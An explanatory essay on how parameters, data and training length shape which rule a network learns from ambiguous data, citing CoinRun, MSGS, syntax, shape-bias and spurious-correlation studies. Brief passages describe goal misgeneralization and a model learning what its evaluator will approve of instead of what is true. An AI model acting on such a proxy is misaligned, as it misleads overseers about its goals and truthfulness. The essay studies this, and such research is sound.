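# How Model Scale Changes What AI Systems Learn from Ambiguous Training Data

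## Ambiguous training data, proxy features and the meaning of scale

Machine-learning systems learn rules from examples, and any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. The rule a system learns depends on the system itself as well as on the data. Developers now build neural networks (programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters) with far more parameters than a decade ago, and train them on far more data. Researchers disagree about whether this growth makes a network more likely to learn the rule its designers intended.

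*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The researchers trained a network to play it using reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts the network so that rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. The agent received 10 points for reaching the coin and no other reward. It practised on 100,000 automatically generated levels for 200 million time steps, and in every level the coin was at the far right, next to the end wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end.

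In a further test, the researchers made the end wall permeable. An agent aiming for the wall would have stopped there, but this one kept moving right and passed through all 114 times it reached the wall. However, the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, whether or not a coin was in view. One training run had therefore produced two different proxies for the coin, rightward movement in the agent's behavior and the wall in its reward estimates.

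Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment in their paper *CoinRun* (2023). Their agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a policy that only moves or jumps to the right got it in 55.50%. Their paper promotes a proprietary remedy, but this comparison does not depend on it. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, which was how often an agent would miss an invisible coin that it could hit only by accident. Their agent missed the real coin somewhat less often, so it may not have been completely indifferent to the coin. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect them wherever they were.

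### Definitions

The CoinRun levels were ambiguous training data, meaning data that two or more different rules fit equally well. The coin was the intended feature, the property the designers wanted the agent to act on. The right-hand end of the level was a proxy feature, a different property that coincided with the intended one in training. A spurious correlation is a link between a proxy and the label (the correct answer attached to an example) that holds in training but not in general. In the new levels the agent showed goal misgeneralization, meaning that it kept its skills but pursued a goal other than the intended one.

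*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) defines ambiguity exactly for yes-or-no classification. Two rules, h₁ and h₂, each assign 0 or 1 to any text x. A dataset of texts x with labels y is ambiguous between the rules if y = h₁(x) = h₂(x) for every example. A disambiguating test contains only examples where h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x). The trained model's h₁-accuracy is the share of test examples on which it agrees with h₁. Since its answer to each test example matches exactly one rule, h₁-accuracy and h₂-accuracy add up to 1, and a value of 0.5 means that the model favors neither rule.

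Inductive bias is a learner's preference among the rules that fit its data. Bayes' rule makes its role plain. For two candidate rules and a dataset D,

P(h₁ | D) / P(h₂ | D) = [P(h₁) / P(h₂)] × [P(D | h₁) / P(D | h₂)].

If D fits both rules equally well, the last factor is 1, and the ratio stays the same as before the learner saw any data, however many ambiguous examples are added. Networks do not carry out this calculation explicitly, but some theorists model them as if they did. Under such a model, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, prove that additional examples identify the right task exponentially fast, assuming that the examples for any two tasks differ statistically. Fully ambiguous examples violate that assumption.

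A bias towards simple rules does not always favour the intended one. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives an example. Suppose the intended rule is "accept a string if it consists of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s", and the training set holds only two strings that satisfy it. A list of those two strings can be shorter to write down than the general rule, so a learner that looks for the shortest description may choose the list, which fails on every longer string that satisfies the rule.

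The training data also doesn't determine which feature is the proxy. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which is a mistake only if the designers wanted it to follow shape rather than color.

### Three points at which ambiguity enters a language model

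In pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, a program feeds the network a very large body of text, hides a word or stops before the next one, and adjusts the parameters so that the network predicts the missing word better. This reinforces any habit that helps predict text. Most factual writing online is specific, and much of it is also true, so a habit of completing sentences with something specific will often produce the same text as a habit of completing them with something true. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) separates the two habits by comparing the probabilities a model gives to a correct but general completion and to a specific but wrong one. Smaller models gave higher probability to the correct general completion, while larger models gave higher probability to the wrong specific one. The proposed explanation, that web text is usually specific, is plausible but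 untested.

Fine-tuning is a later, narrower round of training that adapts the pretrained model, often to follow instructions. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced to this stage a tendency of Tülu 3, a model with public training data, to deny some true claims about inventions. About 250 of its fine-tuning examples deny false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. These examples fit both a rule of denying false claims and a rule of denying any claim in this form. After training, the model also denied the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The tendency weakened when the researchers removed the examples, and also when they added questions about true inventions with correct answers.

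The prompt, the text a user gives to the finished model, comes last. It can contain examples, and learning a task from them without any change to the model's parameters is called in-context learning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a list of English words paired with their French translations that breaks off after "cheese", which the model should complete with "fromage". Si and colleagues built ambiguous prompts from sixteen examples. In one, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could stand for sentiment or for topic. They then tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on positive restaurant reviews, and it strongly favoured sentiment.

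### What "scale" refers to

People use "scale" for three quantities: the number of parameters, the amount of training data, and the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For a given design, compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of text the network processes, so raising either one also raises compute. Compute can also rise alone if the network goes over the same text again. The three may not all push preferences the same way. Parameters limit what a network can store and calculate, data supplies evidence about which features tend to matter, and longer training gives slow-forming rules time to appear.

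Even careful experiments have trouble varying model size and the amount of training data separately. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained versions of the language model RoBERTa on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the public version, which they estimated had been trained on about 30 billion. They were studying the effect of data, but large networks overfit small datasets (they learn quirks of the particular examples), so the researchers searched for a suitable network size for each amount of data. Models trained on the same amount of data were the same size, but size could differ between amounts.

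Comparisons across released models are much worse in this respect, because those models also differ in their later training. Si and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-3 that differed mainly in pretraining data and in whether OpenAI had tuned them to follow instructions. On tasks about pairs of sentences, the untuned version tended to follow shallow cues such as shared words, while the tuned version followed the meaning. Plotting the two models' preferences against size would have made an effect that probably came from tuning look like an effect of size. The same doubt applies to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026). It finds that the tendency to favour an answer because of its place in a multiple-choice list shrinks as models grow, and that the two largest models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.2, are by far the least affected. Size may well be the cause, but those two models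 also come from different companies with different training recipes, and adding one sentence asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias in almost every model tested.

A better design holds the later training fixed. *RBCorr* (2026) tests a smaller and a larger model from each of three families, before and after instruction tuning. Tülu 3 allows a similar comparison because its versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters share the same supervised fine-tuning data. Murray and colleagues measured three unintended habits that the models learned from this data. All three sizes showed the habits, the smallest most consistently, but the researchers saw no clear pattern with size.

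The same fine-tuning can still affect models of different sizes differently. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes an experiment that left one type of task out of instruction tuning and then tested the models on it. Tuning improved performance on the missing task for models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but worsened it for models with 8 billion or fewer, perhaps because the small models had used all their capacity on the tasks they were tuned on.

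### Representing a feature and preferring it

A model can fail a disambiguating test either because it does not represent the intended feature in usable form, or because it represents the feature but still sorts new examples by the proxy. A model is said to prefer a feature, with no implication that it wishes for anything, if it relies on that feature when generalizing from examples that another feature fits equally well.

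Warstadt and colleagues designed their experiments around this difference. They first ran control tasks, in which they fine-tuned each model on data where only one feature predicted the label, then tested it on sentences built from different templates. If a model scored below 0.7 on the Matthews correlation (a measure that runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for guesswork), they concluded that it did not represent the feature well enough and dropped the results that depended on that feature. They then fine-tuned the models on ambiguous data. In one task, every sentence whose main verb ended in "-ing" also contained the word "the", and no other sentence did. Each test sentence had only one of these two properties. A score of 1 meant that the model always relied on the verb form, and −1 meant that it always relied on the presence of "the".

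They also measured the strength of a model's preference by replacing 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training examples with disambiguating ones, called inoculation data. The less of this data it takes to make a model switch rules, the weaker its preference for the proxy. The randomly placed coins in 2% of CoinRun levels were also disambiguating examples. Models pretrained on little text passed most of the controls but still followed the surface cue.

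The same gap appears in a far more capable system. Murray and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13, and it answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. It rejected "Is 2+5=7?" in all of 20 trials and "2+5=7?" in none. The model can clearly do the arithmetic, but its answer depends on how the question is worded. The training data is not public, so it is unknown which examples caused this.

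The two properties affect each other. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on artificial data in which they controlled how useful each feature was. Training partly suppressed the features that the task did not need. In some cases, an easy feature that weakly predicted the label suppressed a harder feature that predicted it better. A network that relies on a proxy for long enough may therefore represent the intended feature less well.

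If larger models do better on a disambiguating test, they may be able to represent the intended feature when smaller models cannot, or smaller models may represent it too but not rely on it. Larger models can probably represent more features of every kind, including proxies, so this growth alone is not enough to predict which feature they will use.

### Curve shapes and two expectations

The effect of scale can be plotted with scale on the horizontal axis, usually in powers of ten, and the share of disambiguating examples on which a model follows the intended feature on the vertical axis. The curve can rise, for example if growth makes the intended rule more attractive, or fall, as with the wrong but specific completions above. When the vertical axis shows performance on a task, a fall is called inverse scaling. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, collected examples of it.

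The trend with scale can also reverse. The curve is U-shaped if small models guess and score about 0.5, medium models follow the proxy and score well below 0.5, and large models rely on the intended feature. It is an inverted U if medium models learn the intended rule and larger ones then detect a subtler cue that predicts the training labels even better. A study with only three model sizes may cover only the falling side of a U and report a steady fall.

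Scores at the left end of any such curve are hard to interpret because 0.5 can mean that a model has no preference or that it cannot do the task. Control tasks help to distinguish the two. Si and colleagues mostly left out smaller models because these often did no better than chance on some of the tasks. A score of 0.1, however, shows that a model detects the proxy reliably, since it could not otherwise be wrong so often.

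Some researchers expect the curve to rise. They reason that pretraining on more text teaches a model which features usually matter, so it starts any new task with a better prior and can easily adopt an abstract rule if it has already learned the concept. Warstadt and colleagues interpret their results this way, but note that the models they tested needed enormous amounts of text to reach that point.

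The opposing view is that training rewards whatever predicts the label, so it does not discourage a network from relying on a cue that never fails in training, and a larger network can pick up fainter cues. In CoinRun, changing the levels fixed the problem without any change in the size of the network. When the labels come from an evaluator, a person or program whose judgement supplies the training signal, the best predictor of the label may be what the evaluator believes, whether or not it is true.

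The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a more abstract rule is not always the intended one. When the proxy is a punctuation mark or the word "the", a growing preference for abstract rules leads a model away from it. But "what the evaluator will approve of" is as abstract as "what is true", so a model that reliably preferred abstract rules could learn either.

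## How more pretraining data shifts preferences from surface cues to abstract ones

The clearest evidence that the curve can rise comes from Warstadt and colleagues' RoBERTa experiment, in which every proxy was a surface cue such as title case or the word "the". They called their test set MSGS (Mixed Signals Generalization Set).

### The MSGS tasks

MSGS pairs each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features to make 20 ambiguous yes-or-no tasks. The linguistic features are whether a sentence contains an irregular past-tense verb, whether it contains an adjective, whether its main verb ends in "-ing", and whether it is built like "Sue is eager to sleep", where "eager" describes Sue, or like "Sue is likely to sleep", where "likely" describes her sleeping. The surface features are whether the sentence begins with "the", whether it contains "the", whether "the" comes before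 "a", whether it exceeds a certain length, and whether it is in title case.

These are sentences from the task that pairs the form of the main verb with the presence of "the":

| Used for | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | yes | yes | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. |
| Training | no | no | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. |
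| Inoculation | yes | no | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed some vase. |
| Inoculation | no | yes | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying the vase. |
| Test | yes | no | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. |
| Test | no | yes | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. |

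Each sentence has exactly one verb in "-ing", so a model cannot follow the linguistic rule just by looking for that ending and has to work out which verb is the main one. Checking for the word "the" is a much easier way to tell the two training sentences apart. The correct label always depends on the main verb, and the test sentences come from different templates. In this example, the main verb comes last in the test sentences but near the start of the training sentences, so a model that had only memorised the training patterns would fail.

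The researchers called their measure the linguistic bias score. It is the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and the linguistic labels on the test sentences:

score = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN are the numbers of "yes" and "no" sentences that the model classifies correctly, FP is the number of "no" sentences it marks "yes", and FN is the number of "yes" sentences it marks "no". The test set has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" sentences. If the model makes equally many errors on both, the score is 2a − 1, where a is the share of sentences on which it follows the linguistic rule. A model that follows the rule three times out of four therefore scores 0.5.

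The researchers used the public RoBERTa and 12 other models, three for each of four amounts of pretraining text, from 1 million to 1 billion words. They fine-tuned each model on nine control tasks and on the 20 ambiguous tasks with four different shares of inoculation data. They did this with three learning rates, which set how much each example changes the parameters, for a total of 267 runs per model and 3,471 overall.

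### How much evidence it took to change a model's rule

Only the control tasks for the adjective and "eager" features caused trouble, with models pretrained on less than 100 million words doing poorly on them. The researchers also tried an antonym task but dropped it because, even with unambiguous data, only the public RoBERTa could do it.

On fully ambiguous data, only the public model, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words, followed the linguistic rule with any regularity, and it still followed the surface cue much of the time. The other models all leaned clearly towards the surface cue, but they responded differently to the inoculation data. Those pretrained on 1 billion words switched to the linguistic rule when between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training sentences were disambiguating. Those with 10 million and 100 million words switched between 0.3% and 1%, and those with 1 million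 never completed the switch.

Each task has 10,000 training sentences, so shares of 0.1%, 0.3% and 1% amount to 10, 30 and 100 sentences. Pretraining on 1 billion words instead of 10 million therefore reduced the number of disambiguating sentences needed per task by at most 90. More text weakened the preference for the surface cue, but on tasks this simple a few dozen well-chosen examples had the same effect.

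Results varied widely between surface features. Most models ignored sentence length and followed the linguistic rule even without inoculation. Title case was much harder to override, and "the" and word order fell in between. When title case competed with irregular verbs, the models trained on 100 million and 1 billion words both needed 1% inoculation data to follow the verbs reliably, while the public RoBERTa needed 0.1%. When the competing cue was the presence of "the", only the public RoBERTa usually followed the linguistic feature without inoculation.

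### What else changed along with the amount of text

The model size was chosen separately for each amount of data, but the models selected for 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words all had 125 million parameters. Only the models trained on 1 million words were smaller, at 45 million. The change in the switching point between 10 million and 1 billion words is therefore due to the data, or to the training that went with it, and not to parameter count.

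The results at the two ends of the range are less certain. The models trained on 1 million words were very poor language models, with a perplexity between 134 and 153, compared with about 11 for the 10-million-word models and about 4 for the 1-billion-word ones. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model's predictions leave open for each gap, so lower is better. The 1-million-word models' failure to switch may therefore be weak evidence about the preferences of a working language model.

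The public RoBERTa is the only model in the comparison trained on 30 billion words, and no model was trained on an amount between 1 billion and 30 billion. It has the same number of parameters as the larger of the new models, but its developers trained it on web pages, news and stories as well as the Wikipedia articles and books that Warstadt and colleagues used. The change from a surface preference to a linguistic one could be due to thirty times more text, a different mixture of text, or both.

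### Rules of syntax

Turning statements into questions involves a similar choice between rules. A learner could turn "The zebra does chuckle" into "Does the zebra chuckle?" by moving either the first auxiliary verb (a word such as "does" or "has") or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Linguists call the first rule linear, because it depends only on word order, and the second hierarchical, because it depends on how clauses nest. The rules give different questions for "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". The linear rule gives "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?", while the hierarchical rule gives the correct "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too few sentences that distinguish the rules to learn the hierarchical one from examples, and so must be born with a preference for it.

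McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, looked for such a preference in small networks with no pretraining. They trained 100 copies of each design on ambiguous data, each from a different random starting point. Small design differences had large effects. The LSTM, a common type of network that reads one word at a time, typically moved the main auxiliary in 5% of test questions or fewer. A similar network, the GRU, did so in 78% with one kind of attention (a mechanism for looking back at earlier words) and in 17% with another. The random starting point also mattered, with copies of one design ranging from 17% to 90%. The only networks that followed the hierarchical rule on both this task and a second one, about verb tense, were those that received the correct grammatical tree for each sentence. McCoy and colleagues concluded that learning syntax as humans do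 may require a network with grammatical structure built in.

Pretraining weakens that conclusion. In *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?*, Warstadt and Bowman (2020) fine-tuned Google's language model BERT on four ambiguous tasks, 20 times each. They measured how often it classified both sentences in a matched pair correctly. Random guessing would do this 25% of the time. On a question task similar to the one above, all 20 runs scored over 99%. On a task about reflexive pronouns ("himself" or "themselves"), the median was over 92%, although some runs got only about half the pairs right.

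In the third task, BERT had to determine whether the verb in a subordinate clause was in the past tense. The median was again over 99%. This is the most informative result, because the rule is arbitrary and BERT could not have succeeded just by recalling which sentences are grammatical. On the fourth task, which concerned words like "any" that normally need a negation, the median was about 0%.

This experiment has two weaknesses. It had no comparison model without pretraining, so the researchers had to rely on earlier results from McCoy and colleagues. Some unnoticed surface rule might also happen to give the same answers as the hierarchical one. Warstadt and Bowman estimated the probability of such a coincidence in at least three of the four tasks at about 5%, assuming that any surface rule was equally likely to produce each of the four possible ways of classifying a pair.

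*Coloring the Blank Slate* (2022) found that models that generate text also got their preference for hierarchical rules from pretraining, and that architecture alone did not produce it. But the pretrained models in these experiments were both large and trained on a lot of text, so the paper left open which of the two was necessary.

### Separating the amount of text from the size of the network

In *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, Mueller and Linzen (2023) varied model size and pretraining data separately. They began with T5 models, Google language models that turn one text into another, ranging from 16 million to 220 million parameters and all pretrained on the same 34 billion words of web text. After fine-tuning on ambiguous data, larger models tended to follow the hierarchical rule more often, but on question formation the rank correlation between parameter count and following that rule was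 only between 0.5 and 0.6.

Where the extra parameters went mattered more. Tay and colleagues, who had trained these models, also released versions of the largest one, each with a single dimension changed, and Mueller and Linzen fine-tuned those as well. When they regressed accuracy on parameter count (rescaled to the same range), the slope was 0.70 when the parameters came from additional layers, 0.25 when they came from wider layers of one kind, and 0.13 when they came from longer word representations. A wide model with four layers had more parameters than a narrow one with twelve, but did no better on question formation and significantly worse on turning active sentences into passive ones. Mueller and Linzen suggest that a deep network can build larger phrases from smaller ones layer by layer, which would suit nested grammar.

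They then pretrained their own models on small amounts of text. All the models below had eight layers, and the figures are the share of test questions that began with the main auxiliary:

| Parameters | Pretrained on 5 million words of speech to children | Pretrained on 10 million words of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| 23 million | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| 50 million | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| 75 million | 0.73 | 0.46 |
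| 157 million | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| 268 million | 0.57 | 0.26 |

When the pretraining text is held fixed, accuracy rises and then falls as the network grows. The fall is probably due to overfitting, since a network with 268 million parameters can easily memorise the quirks of 5 million words. The exact peak is uncertain because the researchers pretrained each model only once, and the standard deviation between fine-tuning runs was as high as 0.10.

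The amount of text a 75-million-parameter model needed to follow the hierarchical rule in more than half the test questions depended on the kind of text. It needed 5 million words of speech to children, 100 million words of either general web text or Simple Wikipedia (which uses short sentences and common words), or 1 billion words of ordinary Wikipedia. More text of the same kind helped, but the model needed 200 times as much ordinary Wikipedia text as speech to children. Adding the speech to children to 100 million words of web text did not help. Accuracy was 0.60 with it and 0.67 without it, a difference within the noise.

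Ordinary Wikipedia was the least effective text that Mueller and Linzen tested, and web text achieved the same result with a tenth as much data. The MSGS models were trained heavily on Wikipedia, while the public 30-billion-word RoBERTa had a large share of web text. Some of RoBERTa's advantage over the MSGS models may therefore come from the kind of text rather than the amount.

### Longer training and the spread between runs

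The preference can also change without more data. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, from scratch on 100,000 ambiguous examples. The networks soon scored near 100% on new examples of the same kind, which is about when earlier researchers had stopped training. Murty and colleagues continued for 300,000 steps. Average accuracy on test questions that separate the two rules eventually rose from below 40% at the usual stopping point to about 80%, and some runs came close to 100%. This delayed change is called grokking. If it is common, some earlier reports that networks without pretraining follow only linear rules, including the one in *Coloring the Blank Slate*, reflect training that ended too early.

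Murty and colleagues trained networks with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers, and again intermediate depths worked best. Most runs at those depths succeeded, while the shallowest and deepest networks mostly failed. The T5 models, by contrast, were still improving at 12 layers, perhaps because they had 34 billion words to learn from. Mueller and Linzen's results fit this explanation, because going from 8 to 16 layers made almost no difference on either of their two small corpora. Murty and colleagues did not vary the amount of data, so their experiment cannot confirm it.

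Averages over runs can also mislead. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), 79 transformers all learned the ambiguous question task perfectly, but on the disambiguating test one group followed the linear rule and the other followed the hierarchical rule. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) also found two distinct outcomes while varying the number of layers and the proportion of training sentences with clauses nested in the middle. None of those nested sentences was a question, and the question examples were always ambiguous, so the only hint about which rule to use came from other kinds of sentence. Pretraining may provide hints in a similar way. When an average rises with scale in experiments like these, it is probably because more runs learn the hierarchical rule, not because every run shifts a little. A developer who trains one large model gets only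 one of the possible outcomes.

The variety of examples may matter as much as their number. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Kawata and colleagues that transformers learn a position-based shortcut when the training data has little variety and a general rule when it is varied, and that the change between the two is abrupt.

### Shape and texture in images

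An image classifier can recognise objects by shape or by texture. In ordinary photographs a cat has both the outline and the fur of a cat, so either feature predicts the label. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) showed that classifiers need little information about shape. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the correct answer among its top five guesses for 70% of the images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

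To find out whether classifiers use shape or texture, the researchers made 1,280 images in which the two conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used only objects and textures that all their networks had classified correctly on their own, which serves the same purpose as the MSGS control tasks. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, among those that match either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for human observers and ranged from 17.2% to 42.9% for four standard networks trained on ImageNet.

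Measurements of texture preference depend on how the images were made. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) argues that the images contain much more texture than shape, because the texture often fills the background too. In its experiments, one network's texture preference fell in proportion as the background faded to white. This makes it hard to say how strongly any one network prefers texture, but is less of a problem for comparing networks on the same images.

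Larger scale is associated with much stronger shape bias. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a shape bias of 87% for a model of that size, compared with 20–30% for most earlier models. However, its developers also pretrained it on 4 billion images, far more than ImageNet contains, so both parameters and data had increased. Other work suggests that data plays a role. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that some models trained on very large datasets made errors more like those of humans. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) found that models trained on more data relied more on joining separate fragments into an outline, an ability that tends to accompany shape bias.

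Changing the training images can have nearly the same effect without any increase in scale. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly selected painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 network had a shape bias of 22% when trained on the originals and 81% on the repainted versions, with the same number of parameters. The repainted images are disambiguating examples, but they make up the entire training set, whereas 1% or less was enough in MSGS.

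*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) used a training schedule modelled on how human sight develops. One version of the schedule raised shape bias from 0.34 to 0.90 in networks far smaller than the largest vision models and trained on far less data. That version reduced accuracy somewhat, but another raised shape bias from 0.32 to 0.73 with about the same accuracy as ordinary training.

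Large models that handle both images and text do not have one fixed preference either. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, gave three of them ambiguous examples in the prompt, such as a green cube called a "dax" and a yellow sphere called a "fep", and then asked about a yellow cube. The models favoured shape overall, usually more strongly when they received pictures instead of descriptions. Mentioning the colour first in a description shifted the answers towards colour. Each model's parameters stayed the same across these prompts, so its size and pretraining data cannot fully determine which feature it will use.

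## How extra capacity can make a network rely on spurious features

The largest vision models in the shape-bias comparisons had both more parameters and more training data. Adding parameters while keeping the training set fixed can have the opposite effect and make a network rely more on the proxy. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) documented this and proposed an explanation in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*.

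Most of their training examples were ambiguous, fitting both the intended rule and the proxy rule, but a small share fitted only the intended one. These exceptions serve the same purpose as inoculation data in MSGS, so the experiments test whether a larger network still learns from them.

### Worst-group error on two image datasets

In one dataset, CelebA, the network has to decide whether the celebrity in a photograph is blond. Gender is the proxy, because few blond people in the training set are men (1,387 of the 162,770 photographs show blond men). In the other, Waterbirds, the network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The background usually matches the bird, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

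Each combination of label and proxy forms a group, so each dataset has four. Worst-group error is the error rate in the group where the model does worst:

worst-group error = max over groups g of P(model is wrong | example belongs to g).

A model can misclassify most blond men and still have a low average error, since they make up less than 1% of the photographs. Ordinary training minimises the average loss (a penalty for wrong or unconfident answers), so it gives such a small group little influence. Sagawa and colleagues therefore used a reweighted objective, which divides the loss on each example by p_g, the share of training examples in its group:

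reweighted loss = average over training examples of (1/p_g) × loss.

This gives every group the same total weight, but the developers need to know which group each training example belongs to.

For CelebA, the researchers trained a ten-layer image network at widths from 1 to 96. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% in training and 25.6% in testing. Networks wide enough to fit every training example had a worst-group test error above 60%, worse than guessing. For Waterbirds, the researchers took features from a fixed, pretrained network, combined them into between 1 and 10,000 random mixtures, and trained a simple classifier on the mixtures. The lowest worst-group test error was 26.6%, with 90 mixtures. Classifiers with enough mixtures to fit all the training data had worst-group test errors of at least 42.4%.

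Average test error improved with size on both datasets, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen a large model.

### The cost of memorising exceptions

The large models fitted every training example in the smallest groups but had their highest test error rates on those groups. Sagawa and colleagues call this memorising, because the models must have fitted these examples through details that do not carry over to new ones. A small network cannot memorise, so it has to learn a rule that also works for the upweighted exceptions. A large network can use the proxy and memorise the exceptions, or use the intended feature and memorise whatever that feature gets wrong. The researchers hypothesise that training favours whichever rule leaves fewer examples to memorise.

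One experiment used 3,000 artificial data points, each labelled +1 or −1. Each point has 100 "core" numbers, centred on the label with variance 100, and 100 "spurious" numbers, centred on a second attribute with variance 1. The attribute matches the label for 90% of the points, which form the majority groups. The lowest worst-group error was 28.5%, from a small model, while the error of very large models levelled off at about 55%. Extra parameters no longer did harm when the researchers replaced the spurious numbers with noise centred on zero, or when they made the groups equal in size.

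Sagawa and colleagues did not publish how many points each rule would leave to memorise, but their settings are enough to calculate an illustrative count. The best rule that uses only the core numbers takes the sign of their average. The average of 100 numbers with variance 100 has variance 1, so it has the wrong sign with probability Φ(−1), or about 16%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The average of the spurious numbers has variance 0.01, so its sign almost always matches the attribute, and the spurious rule fails only on the minority points.

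| Training set | Points | Misfitted by the spurious rule | Misfitted by the core rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% in the majority groups | 3,000 | 300 | 476 |
| 80% in the majority groups | 3,000 | 600 | 476 |
| 90%, then cut to equal groups | 600 | 300 | 95 |

The spurious rule leaves fewer points to memorise than the core rule at 90% but more at 80%, and the switch happens at about 84%. This count assumes that every point is equally hard to memorise and that a model uses only one kind of feature. Real models can use both kinds, so the actual switching point could be different.

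The paper also proves a version of the argument for a linear model with one core number, one spurious number and N noise numbers per example. If the model can fit all the training data, training without regularization (a penalty on large weights) leads to the same classifier, up to scale, as solving

minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w · xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i,

where w is the list of the model's weights, xᵢ is an example and yᵢ its label. When N is large, the noise numbers of any two examples are almost unrelated. The model can then memorise an example by adding a multiple of its noise to w, which barely changes the other predictions. Each memorised example makes ‖w‖² larger, so the smallest solution tends to be one that memorises little. For some constants γ₁, γ₂ and γ₃, the two kinds of solution compare as follows:

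- there is a solution that ignores the core number and has ‖w‖² ≤ γ₁² + γ₂n_min/σ²
- every solution that ignores the spurious number has ‖w‖² ≥ γ₃n/σ²

Here n is the number of examples, n_min the number of exceptions and σ² the total variance of the noise. If exceptions are rare enough, the spurious solution is smaller. The theorem covers cases where majority examples outnumber exceptions by at least 2,000 to 1, the core number is noisy and the spurious one is nearly noiseless. In these cases, worst-group error is at least 2/3 when N is large enough, while a model without noise numbers can stay below 1/4. CelebA and Waterbirds are far less imbalanced, so the theorem shows that the mechanism is possible but not that it caused the results on those datasets.

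The proof also assumes that the proxy is less noisy than the intended feature, which Sagawa and colleagues say may not hold. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, the intended feature predicts the label perfectly and the proxy agrees with the label in 90% of training examples, but the proxy takes larger values, so the model learns it faster. If the examples have no individual noise, the model relies on the proxy at first, then shifts to the intended feature to fit the exceptions. If each example has its own noise, the model memorises the exceptions and keeps relying on the proxy. The spurious correlation is equally strong in both cases, so the different outcomes come from the model's ability to memorise.

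There is some evidence of memorising in real networks too. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, applied a fixed disturbance to the training inputs of fully trained models. Predictions flipped far more often for examples that break the spurious correlation, as one would expect if the model had fitted those examples one by one. *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (2025) found that models also leak more private information about groups of examples that break the correlation. In CelebA, the most exposed group was about ten times as vulnerable as the least exposed.

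### Why removing data worked better than reweighting it

Reweighting is meant to protect the exceptions, but it has little effect on a model that can fit every training example, because the model can bring the loss on each one close to zero whatever the weights are. In the linear case, the solution is exactly the same with or without reweighting.

Sagawa and colleagues had more success with subsampling, in which they randomly discarded examples until every group was as small as the smallest. This changes which rule misfits fewer points. In the last row of the table above, the spurious rule still misfits 300 points, but the core rule now misfits only 95. On CelebA, subsampling kept just 3.4% of the training data. A large network trained on it had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, compared with 25.6% and 11.3% for the best reweighted network, which was the smallest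 one. With subsampling, larger models did better on both measures. However, ordinary training on all the data had an average error of 4.6%, so subsampling improved accuracy for blond men but considerably reduced overall accuracy.

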